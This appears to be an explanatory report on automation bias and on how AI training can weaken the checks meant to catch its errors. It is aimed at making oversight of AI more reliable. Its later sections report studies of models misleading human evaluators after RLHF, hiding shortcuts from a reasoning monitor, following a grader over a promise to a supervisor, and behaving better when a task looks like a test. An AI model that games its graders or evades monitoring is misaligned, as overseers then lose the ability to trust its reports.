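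Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. They explained it mainly in terms of attention, since people doing several things at once tend to look less at whatever a machine is already monitoring.

The physician makes both kinds of error in the liver case. She accepts the wrong cause (commission), and because the report doesn't mention that the patient stopped drinking, she overlooks it (omission). Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because nothing in the report prompts her to look. The NHS readers' extra misses were errors of omission.

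Dratsch and colleagues tested commission in another experiment that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison of right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

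The bias may have little to do with machines. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A company that had people write its drafts would still face the problem, but different writers would make different mistakes, while one model can repeat the same mistake in every draft.

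### What happened when the advice was wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports its account of automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*. Participants recruited online saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which participants had to mark as correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make on this task. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

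Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that did not fit the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the missed errors but not the accuracy. For a safety check, the missed errors are usually the more important result, because a missed error can harm a patient, while a false alarm takes some time to resolve.

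Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion from the AI, so we can't tell which mistakes they copied and which they would have made anyway. However, one table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting rule, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. If they had simply been deferring to the AI, most would have accepted that figure. So participants probably missed many of the definition errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which they would also have lacked if they had worked alone.

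Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to separating the two by recording people's judgements before and after they saw a model's answer. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They estimated how likely they were to be right, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

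Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave to that answer rose about 2.2-fold when it was wrong, compared with 4.5-fold when it was right. Each person had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of these 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer rather than its original one. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or combined several of its replies to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent with one another.

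The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They judged a question alone, read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, judged again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave of the study didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. If so, checking the hospital letter helps the physician less when she goes to it to confirm a conclusion she has already read.

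The freelancers' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received a list of research questions written by the model. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. The freelancers were still the weaker check on the model, because they had moved towards its wrong answers, which the ten had not seen. Accuracy also varied much more among the ten. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 freelancers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was very small and wasn't part of the random assignment, so this comparison is only suggestive.

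Bowman and colleagues had earlier found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people's own knowledge had probably contributed. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and relied on the model for the rest. A physician can likewise catch errors by using knowledge the model lacks, but this advantage will shrink as models learn more.

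*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points.

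The 14 points are an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered the average on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice. Because every physician had the training and access to AI advice, the trial shows that training didn't prevent the effect, but not whether it reduced it or how well physicians would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

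### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave medical students or other experts work that wasn't part of their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The studies that had experts do a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

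Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the other studies arose because participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the NHS readers and Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing familiar work and still followed the AI's errors. But their readings didn't affect any patient, and they may be more careful in a real clinic. The decisions of the physicians in the Pakistani trial didn't affect patients either, because the cases were invented.

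The best evidence that AI can improve human checking comes from a large Swedish trial with real patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate didn't bring more false alarms. Sánchez adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

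*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in this workflow first sorted the examinations by risk, sending high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. The second reader could therefore concentrate on the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. The AI also drew attention to particular findings, which a radiologist can check by looking at that part of the image. The radiologists had the mammogram itself throughout, so they still had the evidence of anything the AI overlooked.

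The drug maker's physician is in a worse position to catch errors. She gets a conclusion in fluent prose, and to check it she has to open the letter and reason through the case herself. Sánchez suggests this difference is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores on complex cases (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's explanation is plausible but untested. The Swedish trial compared whole workflows, so it doesn't show which feature produced the gain.

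In ScreenTrustCAD, another study of breast screening, an examination went to a consensus meeting if the AI's risk score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This procedure found more cancers than two radiologists alone. The radiologists read the examinations without seeing the AI's results, so the improvement suggests that the AI catches some cancers that two radiologists both miss. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, an AI and one radiologist detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

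The Swedish gain is compatible with the losses in the NHS experiment. Suppose an AI system marks 85% of cancers, and radiologists detect 88% of these with the marks, up from 74% without them. Suppose also that their detection of the other 15% falls from 71% to 39%, as it did among the NHS readers. Overall detection still rises from about 74% to 81%, close to the Swedish figures. But the share of all cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss grows from about 4% to 9%. More patients benefit than lose, although radiologists become a weaker check on the AI's omissions.

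The same problem affects a trial that compared clinicians who saw an AI's analysis before making their own judgement with clinicians who saw it afterwards. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who followed it would usually do well in either order. Their scores on the points the AI got wrong would be needed to tell whether order affects how many of its errors they catch.

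The order of answering did affect the AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the conversation, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these conversations, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had answered first. A physician who includes her own view when asking a model for a second opinion may therefore get a response that repeats it.

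### Conditions that change how much people catch

Beck and colleagues changed how much effort it took to disagree by adding one field to a form. At the drug maker, the difference in effort could be much larger, since the physician can accept a report with one click but may have to write a justification and reopen the case to reject it. Even without a rule against rejecting reports, this design makes accepting them easier on a busy day.

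Time pressure has a similar effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own estimates towards an AI's, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. The average was 0.51, so an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI's 60% would typically settle near 50%. The AI's influence was stronger when the experts had less time. Moving halfway makes the expert's final estimate a less independent check, though it isn't itself a mistake, because the AI's estimate may be more accurate.

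Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, though even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants a week before the task and found that those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. A company that picks its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers could therefore be picking the people who miss the most errors.

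There is less evidence about accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the conditions that seem to change the bias, but paying people for accuracy made no clear difference in the experiments by Beck and colleagues or in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. A small bonus is a poor proxy for professional responsibility, though. Sánchez points out that physicians may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, so responsibility can also push them toward either choice. If their company investigates only the cases in which they overruled the model, agreeing is safer for them.

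Errors are also far more common in experiments than at work. Recommendations were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases for Dratsch's radiologists and in 3 of 6 for the Pakistani physicians. Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If only one in 50 of the reports the drug maker's physician reads contains an error, she may catch a smaller share of errors than people do in a test, because people tend to overlook what they seldom encounter. But a wrong suggestion about an obviously healthy patient might stand out more than it would in an experiment full of difficult cases.

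People's reliance on a system can also change as they gain experience with it, as several studies in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) found. A measurement of reliance from the first month may therefore be out of date a year later.

Skills can decline when people stop practising them. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after AI assistance became routine there. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be due to beginners who had never learned the skill.

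Differences in patients or season could have caused some or all of the drop, because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random and followed them for only three months before and after the model was introduced. The study also doesn't show that any loss was permanent. But if the effect is real, it undermines the common plan of having people take over when the AI fails. Physicians working alone would also miss more than they did before, so a company that measured their miss rate before introducing the model would overestimate the protection it has now.

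### Reading override rates and time per case

Most companies can easily count how often their staff reject the model's output. This override rate depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors people catch and how many correct outputs they reject. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of reports, and the physician checking them catches every error and raises no false alarms. She overrides 2% of reports, and no errors remain. If the model is wrong in 20% of reports and she catches one error in ten, again with no false alarms, she still overrides 2%, but errors remain in 18%.

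To tell whether the model is good or the physician is inattentive, the company needs to examine the reports she accepted. Someone who hasn't seen the model's conclusions can judge a random sample of these cases from the source documents. Suppose she overrides 2% of reports, correctly each time, and 2% of the sampled reports turn out to be wrong. About 4% of the drafts then contained errors, and she caught roughly half of them. The company can also estimate how many errors she catches by planting some in the drafts, provided they resemble the model's real ones.

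A high override rate doesn't prove careful checking either. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of American judges who receive risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. In one randomised trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and the recommendations produced no measurable benefit overall. In a separate study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of other information about the defendant. Others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The company should therefore check whether the physician's overrides were right, and whether she made any for reasons unrelated to the medical facts.

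Time per case can rule out a careful review but can't establish that one took place. If the hospital letter takes four minutes to read and the physician signs most reports within 40 seconds, she isn't reading it. Longer times are harder to interpret. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and the average was the same whether or not they judged the figure correctly. Records of which documents the physician opened, and for how long, would be more useful than the total time.

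A compulsory sign-off is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the physician had an opportunity to check. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with an AI system for reviewing research papers. The system required human approval at several points, yet 35% of respondents reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The survey measured reported trust, not whether people skipped checks.

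The company can also withhold the model's report from the physician in a small random share of cases, so that she works from the source documents. Comparing her answers with the model's would show how much their errors overlap when she can't copy it, and repeating the test every few months would reveal a loss of skill. Sánchez recommends evaluating both override rates and tests of unaided skill as safety indicators, although neither has been validated yet. If the physician finds the fact on page four in these cases but misses similar facts in her ordinary work, she still has the skill but has probably stopped opening the letters.

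## Testing a check that the model was trained to pass

Suppose the drug maker uses the physician's decisions to improve its model. Every report she signs unchanged becomes an example of good work for the next round of training, and every report she rejects becomes an example of bad work. She signed the report that blamed alcohol for the liver failure, perhaps through automation bias, so the model learns to write more reports like it. The company measured her miss rate on the old model's errors, so that rate may not apply to the new model, which will make different ones.

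### How training changes what a check misses

Suppose a check can detect 80 of a model's 100 errors, and the developer trains the model by rewarding outputs that pass the check. The model learns to make the detectable errors less often because they lower the reward, but the training doesn't discourage the errors that the check misses. In this example, the detectable errors fall from 80 to 5 and the other 20 remain. The table also includes a second check, which the developer didn't use in training. It misses 20% of the errors that the first check can detect and 70% of those that the first check can't.

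| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first check can see | 80 | 5 |
| Errors the first check can't see | 20 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 25 |
| Miss rate of the first check | 20% | 80% |
| Miss rate of the second check | 30% | 60% |
| Joint miss rate | 14% | 56% |

The first check is unchanged, but it now catches 5 of 25 errors, or 20%. A company that still relied on the old miss rate would infer from the 5 caught errors that there had been about 6 in all and that roughly one had got through, when in fact 20 had. Retesting the check on the original 100 errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would catch 80 of them again. The tester needs errors made by the newly trained model.

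The training may still have been worth doing, since the model makes only a quarter as many errors. If the check is too expensive for everyday use, as a panel of specialists might be, 25 errors now reach the next stage instead of 100. If the company runs the check on every report and corrects whatever it catches, 20 errors get past it with or without the training, but staff have 75 fewer to correct.

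The second check's miss rate doubled because most of the remaining errors are the kind it handles badly. Fourteen errors get past both checks before and after training, but after training they make up more than half of the remaining errors. The error correlation, ρ, barely moves, from 0.44 to 0.41, so a company that tracked only ρ would not notice the higher miss rate. A later check that missed 30% of both kinds of error would still miss 30% after the training. The miss rate rises only for checks that share the first one's weakness, such as an auditor who works from the same coding manual as the physician.

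The example assumes that training doesn't affect the hidden errors, but training can also turn visible errors into hidden ones. If 25 of the 75 errors that disappeared had instead become hidden, the model would make 50 errors, half as many as before training, but 45 of them would get past the check, up from 20.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why this can happen when a model is rewarded for finishing tasks and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking a rule adds 10 points to the reward and getting caught subtracts 30. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so a violation lowers the reward on average. But if it catches only one in ten violations of a particular kind, the expected penalty for that kind is 3 points, and training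 will favour it. Baum argues that further training can make a model better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when the check is a person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well on an automatic prediction of what people will approve. The study trained small open models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from models that had learned to imitate people's judgements. For the programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

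People then judged the output. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. To compare like with like, Wen and colleagues looked at the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward used in training | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
|---|---|---|
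| Imitation of judgements on the same reading task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Imitation of general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The questions were the same in both columns, so difficulty can't explain the rise in accepted errors. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and used the full three minutes on the answers both before and after training. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and accepted errors rose much less.

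These figures may be a poor guide to ordinary training, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. But a company shouldn't use Wen and colleagues' percentages to estimate how much a physician's miss rate will rise after the model has trained on her decisions.

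### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published a more recent example, in which the check was the model's own written reasoning. When a reasoning model is about to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, its reasoning often shows this, so a reader can catch the shortcut even if the final answer looks fine. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning too.

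Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that counted them would have shown a large improvement. But solution features that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, and a check that looks for an admission in the reasoning would have missed all of these.

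If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This is the worse version of the worked example, because the penalty made hidden errors more common instead of leaving their number unchanged.

### Learning what the grader wants

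A model might also learn a more general strategy from training, which is to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what the model believed about its grader.

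Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

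Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing that the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise, believing that the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

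They also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average across 14 evaluations, the models followed the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't simply more obedient to everyone. The trend toward following the grader was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

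None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it failed on three of four evaluations for the model trained to please users.

The finding matters to someone relying on several checks because a model of this kind can do well on a check it never trained on if it can predict what the check rewards. The drug maker's model might cite the hospital letter carefully whenever its instructions mention that an auditor will look at the citations, and less carefully otherwise. A good audit result would then be poor evidence about the reports that nobody inspects.

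### How far held-out checks, varied graders and fresh cases help

A developer can keep some checks out of training. Google's incident gives some evidence that this works. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

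But keeping a check out of training doesn't protect it if it shares a weakness with a check used in training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people checked the programs with tests they wrote themselves, and the model never saw these tests during training. Wrong programs from the trained model could still pass all of them, probably because the tests resembled the simple ones used for the reward. Other parts of training may also weaken a held-out check. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They used imperfect proxies, but they expect this reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

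Training with several different graders should reduce the number of hidden errors. If a second grader can detect 15 of the 20 errors that the first one misses, training on both might leave only 5 hidden errors and a few visible ones. A developer with two good graders should probably train on both. But the developer can then no longer rely on the second grader to measure how many errors remain, because both graders miss most of them. That requires a third check.

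Varied graders may help less against a model that has learned to work out what graders reward in general. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the model correctly guesses what each grader rewards, training has nothing to penalise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) models mathematically how traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. So variety could remove particular blind spots while strengthening the general habit of seeking reward. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger for the kinds of checks a drug maker would use.

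If the model has memorised the old test cases, or did well on them by luck, its score will drop on new ones. But new cases won't reveal a blind spot in the check, because the same check will score them and miss the same kinds of error.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into one. This fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative. Still, testers who want to know how a model behaves at work should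 make the fresh cases look like work and mix them into the normal queue.

### Finding out whether training used a check

A developer can truthfully say that it never trained on a check and still have fitted the model to it. The check's results can reach the model in several ways:

- The developer uses them as a reward or penalty.
- The developer removes training examples that fail the check, or adds ones that pass.
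- A grader used in training learned from the check's past verdicts.
- Staff compare many versions of the model or its instructions and release the one that scores best.

The last of these involves no training on the check. Suppose a company compares 20 equally good versions on a test whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's score will overstate its quality by about 3.7 points on average. With 400 versions, the average overstatement is about 6 points. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on this overstatement for a search that picks the highest-scoring of K answers. The limit grows with the square root of log K, so most of the overstatement comes from the first few comparisons. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't reduce the errors they all share.

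Testing on new cases will reveal the part of the overstatement that was due to luck, but not the part due to a blind spot in the check, because the company has picked the version that benefits most from that blind spot.

A buyer should therefore ask the developer which scores influenced any decision about the model, including which version to release, and how many versions it compared. Training records are better evidence than a policy document, which would not reveal an accident like Google's, where the penalty reached the reasoning. The records should show exactly what text each grader received. If the check runs on a server, the buyer can also look in its log for how often the developer's staff used it before release. A few hundred runs would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the check was only a final test.

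When the developer won't share its records, the company can write a second version of the check, with the same standard and equally hard cases but different wording and formats. If the new model's pass rate is 15 points higher than the old one's on the original check but only 3 points higher on the second version, much of the improvement is probably specific to the original. If the pass rate is 15 points higher on both versions, the company still can't rule out that the model was trained on the check, because both versions may miss the same errors.

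The most direct test is again to look for errors in reports that passed. Suppose the 100 errors in the worked example came from 1,000 reports, one error in each faulty report. After training, the check flags 5 reports in 1,000 and passes 995. If its miss rate were still 20%, about one of those 995 would contain an error, while at the new miss rate of 80%, 20 would. A physician judges a random 200 of the passed cases from the source documents alone. At the new miss rate, she should find about four errors if she catches them all, and the chance that the sample contains none is about 1%. At the old rate, she would most likely find none, so even two errors would be strong evidence that the miss rate has risen.

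This test doesn't show why the miss rate changed. New drugs or longer hospital letters could have the same effect as training. To separate these causes, the company can run the old model on the same recent cases and have the same physician judge a sample of its passed reports. If the check misses a much larger share of the new model's errors than of the old one's, the change in the model is responsible, and the company should stop relying on the miss rate it measured before the upgrade.

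## Auditing from source documents or from model-written summaries

A physician who checks passed reports against the source documents can find errors that the drug maker's auditor can't, because the auditor works from the model's summary. Auditors of company accounts are also moving towards relying on model-written summaries. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, lists summarising meeting minutes and classifying contracts among the current and potential uses of AI in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026). A summary can save hours of reading, but everyone who relies on it will miss whatever it omits.

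### How one omission defeats every reader

Suppose a report contains an error, and one fact in the source documents would expose it. Let s be the chance that the model's summary omits this fact. If it does, no reader of the summary can catch the error, however careful they are. If the summary includes the fact, which has a chance of 1 − s, the first reader still overlooks it with probability m₁ and the second with probability m₂. If the two readers overlook facts independently, both do so with probability m₁·m₂. Adding the two cases gives

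joint miss rate = s + (1 − s)·m₁·m₂

If s is 9% and each reader's own miss rate is 10%, the joint miss rate is 9% + 0.91%, or 9.9%. If both had read the source documents with the same 10% miss rates, it would be 1%. Adding a third reader of the same summary lowers the joint rate only to 9.1%, and no number of readers can lower it below 9%. The beta-factor model has the same kind of floor, but here the company knows the shared cause and can measure it.

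Testing each reader separately would not reveal the problem. Each one misses 18.1% of errors, which is the 9% that the summary hides plus a tenth of the rest. Multiplying the two readers' miss rates gives 3.3%, a third of the true rate at which both miss an error. Even if the readers have never met, the two-check formula gives an error correlation of 0.45.

If one of the two readers works from the source documents instead, the joint miss rate falls to 0.1 × 0.181, or 1.8%. That figure assumes that the omitted facts are no harder to find than the others, which is probably too optimistic, since both models and people can easily overlook a sentence on page four of a letter. If the reader of the source documents misses 30% of the facts that the model omitted and 10% of the rest, the joint miss rate is 3.6%, still much lower than 9.9%.

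The comparison so far assumes that readers miss the same share of errors in a long file as on a single page. People overlook more in long files, so a good summary may reduce the total number of errors missed. A single reader would catch more errors using the summary above if they would miss more than 18% of errors in the full file. With two readers, the summary is better only if each would miss more than 31% in the full file, and with three, more than 45%. The threshold rises because extra readers keep catching new errors in the source documents but soon stop catching new ones in the summary. A company with one reader per file therefore has more reason to use summaries than a company with three.

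The drug maker can measure s without testing any readers. It takes past errors that later diagnoses exposed, finds the fact in the records that would have revealed each error, and checks whether the model's report includes it. If 9 of 100 reports lack the fact, the 95% confidence interval for s is about 5% to 16%.

The test has to use real errors, because a model that got a case wrong may be more likely to leave out the evidence against its conclusion. In the liver case, the sentence about giving up alcohol would have looked out of place in a report that blamed alcohol. A test of facts picked at random from the hospital letters might find that the model keeps 95% of them, even if it omits half of the facts that would expose its mistakes.

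### What model-written summaries leave out

An omission can be as small as a missing qualifier. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader than in the original: dropping the number or group of people it applied to, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation.

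Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many more of the summaries contained one when the model was asked only to summarise the text, and when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

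Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. A company can't assume that such an instruction lowers s, so it should test the exact wording it plans to use. Broad conclusions were much less common when the models were set to produce their most predictable text than at a more typical setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves. This comparison included none of the Claude models, which overgeneralised least on the abstracts.

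Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless, since a result stated in the present tense may be true. They used the original text as their standard and didn't judge whether a broader conclusion was justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. The study also doesn't show whether a reader of the summary would have decided anything differently.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured decisions directly. The study used 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, condensed each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models, from Google and Anthropic, then judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, bad or neutral, once from the original document and once from the summary.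 Because a model can give different judgments when it reads the same document twice, the study also measured that variation.

| What the deciding model read the second time | Decision changed, quarterly reports | Decision changed, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary, with an ordinary request | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary, with a request to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
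| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better supported of two summaries, after a check against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The summaries read well and their facts were generally plausible. To find out what had changed the decisions, Lee and colleagues split each document into individual facts and sorted them into headlines, context and background. Context included the caveats, comparisons and offsetting news that show how much weight a headline deserves. It made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% in the ordinary summaries.

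They then took the summaries that had changed a decision and restored some of the missing facts. Restoring context brought back the original decision in 37% of the quarterly-report cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of background or random facts, so the kind of fact mattered as well as the amount of text. The effect was weaker for investor calls, whose summaries had kept more of the context.

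A safety report emphasizes the history of heavy drinking and treats the two years without alcohol as background. The model's page could suggest the wrong cause even if every sentence in it were accurate. A tester who only checked its statements against the letter would find nothing to correct.

Asking the model to keep caveats clearly improved results for the quarterly reports, at little extra cost. Adding a second model and a check against the original lowered the figures slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Longer summaries didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test with summaries of up to 40 points, decisions still changed far more often than on a second reading of the original.

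These percentages don't estimate s, because a changed decision isn't necessarily a mistake. The decision based on the full document might have been wrong. The readers were also small models, and a human analyst might notice that something is missing and look for it. In a separate trial with a commercial forecasting product, ordinary summaries made forecasts worse. Summaries checked against the source made them about 8% better than full documents did, measured by how well the forecasts matched later share returns. A carefully made summary can therefore help a reader, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

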